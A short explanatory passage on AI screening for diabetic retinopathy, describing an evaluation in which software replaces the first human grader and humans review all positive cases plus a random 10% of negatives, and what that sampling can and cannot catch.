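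A photograph that passes the quality check and gets a confident wrong answer will not be flagged. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes an evaluation of 20,258 English screening episodes, which found that automated systems could cost-effectively replace the first human grader if people assessed every positive case and a random 10% of the negative ones. The random check is a partial safeguard. If the software missed 50 diseased eyes, the check would find about five, which is too few to protect individual patients but gives the clinic a way to notice a rise in missed cases.
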